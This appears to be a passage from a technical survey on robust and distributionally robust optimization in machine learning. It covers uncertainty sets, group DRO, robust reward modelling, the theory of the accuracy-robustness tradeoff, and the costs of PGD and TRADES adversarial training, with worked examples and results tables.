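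The two sets can be compared using two scaling factors. The first is how much the observed scenarios and their weighted averages must be scaled up so that each point of the budgeted set has a scaled scenario or average at least as costly in every component. The second is how much the budgeted set must be scaled up to cover the scenarios in the same way. If a planner optimizes against the budgeted set, the solution's worst cost over the observed scenarios is at most the product of the two factors times the lowest worst cost that any solution could achieve over those scenarios. This holds for any problem in which costs and decisions are non-negative.

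Suppose there are three roads, and their observed costs were (1, 1, 0) on one day and (0, 0, 1) on another. The obvious uncertainty set lets each cost range from 0 to 1 and allows two to be high at once. Its guarantee is a factor of 2, because it includes (1, 0, 1), which combines costs from different days. A set that starts from (½, ½, 0) and lets one cost rise by 1 gives a factor of 1.5.

The guarantee requires no statistical assumption, but it covers only the listed scenarios. Finding the best set is slow, but a simple method that uses the observed minimum and maximum of each cost gave nearly optimal solutions in simulations. The bound correlated only weakly with performance (0.33). Fairbrother and colleagues also tested their sets on Chicago traffic data, where Dokka and Goerigk had found budgeted sets to be a poor choice. They evaluated the routes on the same scenarios used to build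 the sets, so their results do not establish how well such routes would do on other days.

### Protection against nearby distributions

Distributionally robust optimization applies the worst case to the distribution of the data. The adversary can choose any distribution Q within a distance ρ of the observed one, P̂, and training minimises the expected loss under the worst choice:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

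If D is a divergence, the adversary can only reweight the examples in the sample. Let rᵢ be the weight on example i, with an average weight of 1. The Pearson, or χ², divergence is the average of (rᵢ − 1)². Reweighting raises the expected loss by the average of (rᵢ − 1)(Lᵢ − L̄), where L̄ is the ordinary average loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as with the ellipsoid, the most the adversary can achieve is

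$$\bar L+\sqrt{\rho}\;\cdot\;\text{standard deviation of the losses}$$

as long as this would not require a negative weight. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) shows that the robust objective closely approximates a penalty of this kind. The robust form is also easier to minimise, because it is convex whenever the loss is, while the variance alone generally isn't. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives a version in which the adversary pays for each change instead of having a limit. With a high enough price λ, the objective is the average loss plus the variance divided by 2λ.

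Suppose 20% of the cases in a sample are rare. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on common cases and 0.9 on rare ones, so its loss has a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.32. Model B has a loss of 0.30 on both. Suppose also that the adversary can change only the share of rare cases. A radius of ρ = 3.84/N then makes the ball match the usual 95% confidence interval for that share.

| Sample size | Highest share of rare cases in the ball | Model A, worst case | Model B, worst case |
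|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.8% | 0.323 | 0.300 |
| 1,000 | 22.5% | 0.280 | 0.300 |
| 10,000 | 20.8% | 0.266 | 0.300 |

With 100 cases, the robust choice is Model B, whose average loss is 0.04 higher than Model A's. With more than about 250 cases, the robust choice is Model A. If the aim is to protect against an unlucky sample, the χ² radius should shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of cases, and the penalty then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

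The radius has to be chosen differently when the data will really change between training and use. If rare cases will become more common next year, ten times as much data from this year does not make a smaller radius safe. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) draw this distinction in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* and keep the radius fixed. At their value of ρ = 0.5, the adversary in the example can raise the share of rare cases to 48%, and Model A's worst-case loss becomes 0.49.

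A divergence ball around a sample contains only distributions over the examples in that sample. A Wasserstein ball also includes distributions with new examples, because it limits how far the adversary can move probability, measured as the share moved times the distance. For a linear classifier with a standard loss such as the logistic loss, and with labels that the adversary cannot change, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus the radius ρ times a norm of the weights. If distance means the largest change to any feature, that norm is the sum of the absolute weights. A radius of 0.1 then adds 0.3 to the loss for the earlier rule with weights (2, −1) and 0.1 for the rule with weights (1, 0).

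The same sum appeared when an adversary shifted every pixel, but there it reduced each example's margin inside the loss. The Wasserstein ball limits only the average movement, so the adversary can move a few examples very far. As a result, the sum becomes a separate penalty added to the loss, like the cruder penalty that worked badly for Goodfellow and colleagues.

If a Wasserstein ball has to contain the true distribution, its radius shrinks slowly as the dataset grows. With N samples in d > 2 dimensions, the radius falls at a rate of about N^(−1/d), so halving it in ten dimensions takes roughly 1,000 times as much data. For a linear classifier, a radius proportional to 1/√N is usually enough because the ball only has to bound the loss, so requiring it to contain the true distribution is more conservative than necessary.

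### When the worst case returns the ordinary classifier

Hu and colleagues prove that a divergence ball may offer a classifier no protection. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the adversary puts as much weight as possible on the mistakes. The total weight it can put on them depends only on the number of mistakes, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error, unless the radius is so large that the adversary can drive the error to 100%.

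If the losses in the example are error rates, Model A is wrong on 26% of cases overall and Model B on 30%. At ρ = 0.5, an adversary who can reweight individual cases raises these rates to 57% and 62%, so Model A still has the lower error. An adversary who can change only the share of rare cases raises Model A's error to 49% and leaves Model B's at 30%.

Training uses a smooth substitute for the error count, but this does not remove the problem. Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, robust training can arrive at the best classifier for the original distribution. With finite data, its solutions are also solutions of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. The steeper loss can still be useful in regression, where training and testing use the same loss.

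Their remedy lets the adversary reweight only groups that the user defines. They tested linear classifiers at ρ = 0.5 on eight datasets, with an adversary that changed how common each class was. The table gives error percentages for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary error, ordinary training | Ordinary error, group version | Shifted error, ordinary training | Shifted error, group version |
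|---|---|---|---|---|
| phishing | 6.1 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| adult | 15.3 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| letter | 14.3 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 39.6 |

The same method with the same radius left the ordinary error unchanged on one dataset and raised it by seven points on another, where it did not lower the shifted error. Reweighting individual examples did worse, raising the ordinary error on all eight datasets and lowering the shifted error on only two.

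### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, allows every mixture of a few known groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so training minimises that group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied group distributionally robust optimization to datasets where a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. A classifier can score well on average by recognising the background. In CelebA, the task is to identify blond hair in celebrity photographs, and the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide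 whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the misleading cue.

At first the method had little effect. Large networks can fit nearly every training example in every group, so the worst-group objective had nothing left to improve. On CelebA, ordinary and group-robust training both ended with 41.1% test accuracy in the worst group. The method worked once Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by using a much stronger penalty on the weights or stopping training early. The table compares those results with standard training, using the strong penalty for the two image datasets and early stopping for MultiNLI.

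| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 96.6 | 60.0 | 84.6 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 93.5 | 41.1 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 81.4 | 65.7 | 77.7 |

Accuracy in the worst group rose by between 12 and 46 points, while average accuracy fell by about one point. The loss is small partly because the uncertainty set contains only mixtures of four or six groups. The researchers chose these groups because they knew the cue.

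Later work attributes much of the gain to simpler causes. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tuned ordinary training for worst-group accuracy on validation data, and it reached 85.5% in the worst group on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, far above the figures in the table. Over four datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% for ordinary training, 80.5% for group DRO and 78.8% for a method that discards examples until all groups are the same size. Group DRO's lead over discarding came from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Discarding also ran seven times faster, although it left only 224 training images on Waterbirds.

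Group balance also explains why retraining only a network's last layer works, according to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). The technique raised worst-group accuracy when the new data was better balanced than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO usually corrected models more fully than last-layer retraining on balanced data. But it often needed several hundred passes through the data, and sometimes more than a thousand, while retraining needed a few passes.

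All these methods need someone to name the right groups, at least for the validation data. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tried different groupings of the same datasets and found that some improved on ordinary training while others lowered worst-group accuracy, which the methods are meant to protect.

### Changing the objective instead of the set

Robust satisficing starts from a performance target instead of a radius. The planner names an acceptable loss τ and looks for the decision with the smallest fragility k, such that for every distribution Q

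$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\;\le\;\tau+k\,D(Q,\hat P)$$

In the example with two models, a target of 0.35 selects Model B, which meets it whatever the share of rare cases. A target of 0.28 selects Model A, because Model B misses it even on the original data. A target can be easier to justify than a radius, since it is in the same units as the loss. However, the planner gives up a fixed limit on the loss, because the loss may exceed the target by an amount that grows with the shift. The choice of model also depends as strongly on the target as it did on the radius.

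A regret objective minimises the largest regret, which is the shortfall between a decision and the best one for the case that actually occurs. It still requires an uncertainty set, but an extreme case counts for less when every decision does badly in it. Suppose the share of rare cases could be anything from 0% to 40%. Model A's largest regret is 0.12, at a share of 40%, and Model B's is 0.20, at a share of zero. The regret objective therefore selects Model A, even though its worst loss is 0.42 and Model B's is 0.30. Minimising regret is also harder to compute than minimising worst-case loss, because it requires the best decision for every case in the set.

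Norton, Takeda and Mafusalov (2017), in *Optimistic Robust Optimization with Applications to Machine Learning*, argue that standard robust optimization wrongly treats the planner as powerless once errors appear. They add a second set, made up of favourable changes the planner can make, such as spending a repair budget. In a linear problem, these changes reduce the reserve needed against errors by the amount they can recover. For example, with 100 terms of size 1, a protection level of 30 and the means to cancel 5 errors, the reserve falls from 30 to 25.

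The subtraction makes the problem non-convex, so the solver may stop at a suboptimal solution. The protection is also limited by the planner's ability to make those changes. In machine learning, the same technique reduces the influence of outliers by discounting the largest errors in the training data. It would also discount a rare group that the model gets wrong, so it can work directly against group DRO.

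### Uncertainty about a learned reward

In language-model training, the objective often comes from data. Developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons between responses and train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those people compared, and training for a high score can lead the language model towards such responses. A robust version of this training maximises the lowest reward over a set of reward models that fit the comparisons.

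Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features φ, with estimated weights θ̂ and an ellipsoid of size Ω around them. The lowest reward in the set is then

$$\hat\theta^{\top}\varphi-\Omega\sqrt{\varphi^{\top}\Sigma\,\varphi}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimated weights and the square root is the standard error of the predicted reward. At Ω = 2, a response with a predicted reward of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.2 scores 0.4. A more familiar response, with a predicted reward of 0.7 and a standard error of 0.05, scores 0.6 and wins. If the unusual response really was better, the user has paid for protection against an error that did not occur. More comparisons reduce the standard error and with it this cost.

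Another possible set contains one preference model for each group of annotators, which turns the problem into group DRO. *STaR-DRO* (2026) measures how group DRO affects performance in supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward model. Standard group DRO lowered the average loss across groups, but it lowered the F1 score by 2.11 points for the main labels and 1.35 for the finer ones. The paper's own reweighting method raised both scores by 1.13 points over plain fine-tuning. Protecting the groups therefore did not require a lower F1 score in that experiment, and the drop came from how the standard algorithm reweighted them.

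## Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

Researchers disagree about whether better training methods could remove the loss of clean accuracy in classifiers that must withstand changes to the input. The loss may be inherent in the task, so that no classifier has both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Or such a classifier may exist, but training does not find it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) distinguishes three possible reasons for this failure: finding the classifier may take too much data, it may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

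### A task with an inherent cost

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct a task in which every classifier faces a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the argument depends on three premises about the features and the adversary.

One feature is reliable but imperfect. It equals the label with probability p, here 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise.

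Many other features are each weakly informative. Suppose there are 100 of them, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0.3 in the direction of the label. Each has the right sign only 62% of the time. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

If the adversary can move every feature by 0.6, it can reverse the weak features by shifting each one's mean from 0.3 to −0.3. The same change only lowers the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, so its sign stays the same.

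| Rule | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy after a shift of 0.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Best use of all 101 features on clean data | 99.95 | at most 0.6 |
| Strong feature alone | 95 | 95 |

A cleverer rule would not escape the tradeoff. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the radius is at least twice the weak features' mean, any classifier with a clean error of at most δ satisfies

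$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

At p = 95%, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The bound holds because two cases produce the same inputs. After the attack, an example with label +1 and a correct strong feature looks the same as an untouched example with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. The classifier must give both the same label, so it gets the second wrong whenever it gets the first right. The first case is 19 times as common as the second, which gives the factor in the bound. The argument does not depend on how the classifier was trained, so unlimited data would not help.

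The conclusion depends on the premises. If the strong feature were always right, using it alone would give 100% accuracy with or without an attack. If the adversary could move each feature by only 0.1, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time, and it beats the strong feature for shifts of up to about 0.135. With more weak features, a smaller attack is enough. For example, 10,000 features with a mean of 0.03 also give 99.9% clean accuracy, and a shift of 0.06 reverses their means.

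A similar tradeoff arises when all the features are continuous. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies two normally distributed classes with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ. The adversary can change the input by a fixed total length. The best weights for clean and for attacked inputs are

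$$w_{\text{clean}}=\Sigma^{-1}\mu,\qquad w_{\text{robust}}=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ grows with the radius. If every feature has the same variance, the two sets of weights are proportional and robustness takes nothing from clean accuracy. If the variances differ among the directions that separate the classes, adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The second feature is more predictive, but an attack of length 0.63 can shift it by more than its mean. The most accurate rule for clean inputs relies mostly on the second feature and is right 99.6% of the time on those inputs, but only 42% of the time under attack. The most accurate rule under attack gives more weight to the first feature and is right 90.2% of the time on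 clean inputs and 79% of the time under attack.

Kumano's theorems are about linear transformers, a simplified version of the networks used in language models. These transformers learn each new task from examples in the prompt. Ordinary six-layer transformers behaved similarly on image tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%.

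### The distance between real classes

The main objection is that real images may not resemble these tasks. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes lie in four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and a subset of ImageNet. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The SVHN figure for training images leaves out three duplicate or very noisy examples, and the ImageNet subset had a few similar exceptions.

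| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

In every row, the distance between classes is more than twice the radius. Yang and colleagues prove that if this holds for all images that could occur, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member has perfect clean and robust accuracy. If CIFAR-10's classes really are 0.212 apart, an attacked image lies at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

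Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to every possible image, while they measured only a finite collection. This weakens the objection considerably, because a sample from the task with 100 weak features would pass the same check. Two examples with opposite labels would fail it if they differed by less than 1.2 in every feature. The chance of that is below 10⁻²⁴ per pair, and a sample of 50,000 has only about 6 × 10⁸ pairs with opposite labels. The classes would therefore look well separated, even though no classifier for that task can be both accurate and robust.

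Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) argues that people are already robust classifiers, because researchers usually choose changes to images that people cannot notice. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use brittle features that people ignore. Both points can be right. If people really are unaffected by the changes, the unavoidable loss of accuracy is at most the amount by which the best model outscores people on clean images.

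*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) limits the unavoidable loss of accuracy when the perturbation radius ε is small, without assuming that the classes are separate. The classifier can be any division of the input space into two regions. The result assumes that each class has a continuous density, and that one class overtakes the other at a steady rate as an input crosses the best clean boundary. Within any bounded region, the best robust boundary then lies within a constant times √ε of the best clean one, or a constant times ε if the clean boundary is smooth. The classes are almost equally likely near the clean boundary, so moving it slightly loses little accuracy.

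This does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues. The constant typically grows with the number of features, so the bound is uninformative for 100 features and a radius of 0.6. The strong feature also takes only two values, which violates the assumption of continuous densities. With finite data, the result from Morris and colleagues requires at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples for d features and a radius of ε. That is about 10¹⁵ examples for 10 features and a radius of 0.1, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features.

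### Why training can miss a classifier that exists

The nearest-class rule depends on knowing every image that could belong to each class, but a training set contains only some of them. Class separation ensures that a new photograph of a dog is far from every cat image in the training set, but not that it is close to any dog image there.

In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, robustness carried over poorly to new images. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 93.5% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images. An ordinary network scored 93.8% on clean test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

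Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced the problem. Yang and colleagues combined it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output near each image. On SVHN, adding dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, while an ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network with dropout reached 86.4% clean accuracy, more than seven points below ordinary training. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is not intrinsic, but their CIFAR-10 results leave most of it unexplained.

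### How much more data robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where a robust and accurate classifier exists but takes much more data to find than one that is only accurate. The two classes are normally distributed with opposite means. The mean vector has length √d, where d is the number of features, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, while a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for 99% robust accuracy at a constant radius ε of up to ¼. When the noise is at its upper limit and the mean vector is itself random, no algorithm can do much better, because the expected robust error is close to one half with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples.

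The extra data reduces the noise in the weights. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 5, and the weights of a linear classifier are the average of the labelled examples. With one example, the margin on a new input averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so errors on unperturbed inputs are very rare. But most of each weight is noise, and the average absolute weight is about 4.1 instead of 1. The adversary can lower the margin by the radius ε times the sum of the absolute weights. At ε = 0.25 this is about 10,200, which makes slightly more than half of the predictions wrong. With four examples, the adversary can lower the margin by only about 5,400, and fewer than 1% of predictions are wrong.

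The extra data requirement also depends on the kind of feature. Schmidt and colleagues study a second task where every feature is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value undoes the attack and needs no more data than ordinary learning. Handwritten digits are close to this case because most of their pixels are nearly black or white.

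Two papers from 2026 prove that robust learning need not require more data than ordinary learning in the worst case over all distributions. Both measure the richness of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, which for linear classifiers is roughly the number of features. In ordinary learning, if some classifier in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed is proportional to the VC dimension divided by the target error. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proves that the same holds for robust learning with any uncertainty set, if some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, also cover the case where no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, and compare the learned classifier's robust error with the lowest in the class.

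These theorems are compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result. On a worst-case distribution over 10,000 features, ordinary linear learning already needs thousands of examples, and robustness increases that number by at most a constant factor. Schmidt and colleagues' task is unusually easy for ordinary learning, so robust learning can need many more examples by comparison.

Unlike normal adversarial training, the 2026 methods train many robust models on random subsamples and take a majority vote. An attack on the vote succeeds only if a single change to the input fools half the models at once, rather than just one model. Voting matters because a single robustly trained model can fail however much data it has. Montasser, Hanneke and Nathan Srebro had earlier found a class of VC dimension 1 in which no method that returns a member of the class can learn robustly.

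The vote reduces the data needed but increases the computation. Montasser proves that for some classes of VC dimension V, any method built on robust training runs needs at least 2^(V+1) − 1 of them, regardless of the amount of data. That is 2,047 runs at V = 10 and about two million at V = 20. Montasser's method needs far fewer runs for linear classifiers and many other natural classes.

A weaker guarantee can also avoid the need for extra data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* constructs a class of models for which protection against nearly all changes requires no more examples than ordinary learning, while protection against every change requires more.

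### How correct extra data can lower clean accuracy

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy more directly than it explains a loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data. Raghunathan and colleagues show that such additions can reduce clean accuracy even though their labels are correct. This can happen even in linear regression without noise, where the true parameters are perfectly accurate and robust.

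Suppose a linear model has more parameters than examples, and training picks the smallest parameter vector that fits the data. The true parameters for two features are (1, 0), but the original data contains no information about either, so ordinary training sets both to zero. Adding one correctly labelled example, (1, 1) with output 1, changes them to (0.5, 0.5), the smallest parameters that fit it. This halves the error in the first parameter, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong by 0.5. If the first feature has variance 1 in the population and the second has variance 10, the expected squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 2.75.

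Their general theorem gives the reduction in clean error from the added data as

$$v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

where v is the part of the true parameters that the new data reveals, w is the part that remains unknown, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The first term is never negative. The second can be negative enough to outweigh it, as it does in the example. Once the data determines every parameter, w is zero and the harm disappears, so this is a cost of learning from too little data.

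Unlabelled data can help recover the lost accuracy. Robust self-training trains an ordinary model, uses it to label additional images, and then trains a robust model on all of the images. In the same linear setting, with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the robust model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's and that its robust error equals its clean error. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) explain why the additional data doesn't need labels in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. They split the robust error into a part for accuracy and a part for stability, and a model can learn to give stable answers without knowing which answers are right.

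Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training | yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The extra images improved both measures for the robust model, but they also improved the ordinary model. When both models were trained with the extra images, the loss of clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Under the theorem's assumptions there would be no loss, but a neural network trained on finite data doesn't meet them, so the remaining 4.6 points could be either inherent or a result of the learning process.

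Training against some uncertainty sets does not reduce clean accuracy. When the same researchers trained against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under attack rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Rotated and shifted photographs resemble other photographs a camera might take, which may be why training on them also helps with ordinary images.

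### Limits of model size and computation

A model may also be too simple to be both robust and accurate. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructs tasks in which simple classifiers are accurate, even under random noise, but no simple classifier is robust. More complex classifiers can be robust, though some of the tasks require exponentially more complexity. Added complexity doesn't help in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

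*The Price of Robustness* (2026), a paper on classifiers that shares its title with Bertsimas and Sim's, proves that a model with too few parameters cannot both fit its training data closely and keep typical inputs far from the decision boundary. This is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust networks had to be larger. Yang and colleagues built proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of their datasets, so for those datasets the obstacle is training, not what a network can represent.

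Computation could be the obstacle even when data and model size are sufficient. Bubeck and colleagues prove that if each task in a finite family has a robust classifier, the number of examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. However, their method tries every candidate, which may take exponential time. They also construct a task that a simple linear classifier learns quickly, and for which a modest number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier. Any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages still needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier for this task. Most common learning methods, including stochastic gradient descent, use data this way. They designed the task to be hard, though, and their theorem does not show whether recognising photographs is hard in the same way.

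### Whether the gap closes with scale

The explanations lead to different predictions about how the gap in clean accuracy between an ordinary model and a robust one changes as both are given more data and parameters.

| Source of the cost | With more data | With a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The task | gap levels off above zero | gap levels off above zero |
| Too little data | gap closes | little lasting effect without more data |
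| Too simple a model | gap levels off above zero | gap closes, given enough data |
| Too little computation | gap may persist | gap may persist |

A fair test keeps the radius fixed and compares standard and robust models of the same size trained on the same data. Adversarial training suits this test better than certified training, which also loses accuracy because its proofs are loose. If the accuracy gap closes as data and model size grow, the loss came from too little data or too small a model. If the gap levels off, the loss could be inherent or computational, since every practical method would fall short in either case.

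Experiments on training-set size have given conflicting results. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were few, mainly on handwritten digits, but that robust models fell behind as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap narrowed with more labelled images. Both patterns are possible in theory. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), which studies how clean accuracy changes with training-set size, cites a proof that more data can widen the gap. According to Raghunathan and colleagues' summary of that paper, the gap first grows and then shrinks to nothing under a weak adversary, but persists even with unlimited data under an adversary strong enough to change the true answer.

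A short range of training-set sizes can therefore be misleading. Researchers who stop while the gap is growing may mistake a temporary loss of accuracy for a permanent one. A shrinking gap may also stop short of zero, as it would in the task with 100 weak features, where the best robust rule remains about five points less accurate. At larger radii, some attacked images no longer show what their label says, so a model marked wrong on them may be correct. A gap that closes at 2/255 is thus only weak evidence about 8/255, where the adversary may be able to reverse features that it could not reverse before.

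## What adversarial training costs image classifiers

The most direct measurements of how much worst-case training reduces performance come from adversarially trained image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 lost about eight points of clean accuracy and withstood attack on fewer than half of the test images. Researchers have since made such networks much more accurate on both clean and attacked images, mostly with far more data and computing power.

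### How the training attack works

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches for the most damaging change δ to an image x with label y. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write each step in this form:

$$\delta_t=\mathrm{proj}_S\Big(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{t-1},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

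The attack starts from a random change within the radius. At each step, it calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then changes every pixel by the same amount α in that direction. It uses only the sign of the gradient because the uncertainty set lets every pixel change by the full radius, however little that pixel affects the loss. The projection then reduces any change larger than the radius to the radius.

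Suppose the radius is 8/255, α is 2/255, and a pixel starts 3/255 below its original brightness. If brightening the pixel raises the loss, the first five steps take its change from the original, in units of 1/255, from −3 up through −1, 1, 3 and 5 to 7. The sixth step would take it to 9, so the projection sets it to 8. It stays there unless changes to other pixels reverse the sign of its gradient. A single large step can't adjust to such reversals, so it is a weaker attack. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against 20.

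After the attack, training treats the altered image as an ordinary example and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on it. This may not lower the worst-case loss, because the new parameters may have a different worst image. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, the gradient at that image gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. The exception was very small networks, some of which ended up assigning every image to the same class, although ordinary training made them accurate.

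### Weighting robust against clean accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the robust error into two parts. One is the clean error. The other, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to succeed. Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part. In the form with a weight β that Raghunathan and colleagues use, the loss for one image is essentially

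$$L(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S} D\big(p_\theta(x+\delta),\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here p_θ(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives the classes, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists agree. The first term rewards the right answer on the unmodified image. The second penalises any change in the answer within the uncertainty set, whether or not the original answer was right. A larger β therefore favours robust accuracy over clean accuracy.

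Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with inputs on a line, divided into segments of length ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker who can move an input by ε can always reach a segment with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error of 50% and a robust error of 50%. As β rises, the best solution moves from the first classifier towards the second.

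Both PGD training and TRADES take a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this compute in forward passes, each of which calculates the network's output once. An ordinary training step takes about three. In a TRADES step with a ten-step attack, the attack takes 21 and the final update takes six, because the loss compares the outputs for two images. The total is 27, nine times as many as an ordinary step.

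### Why researchers test with AutoAttack

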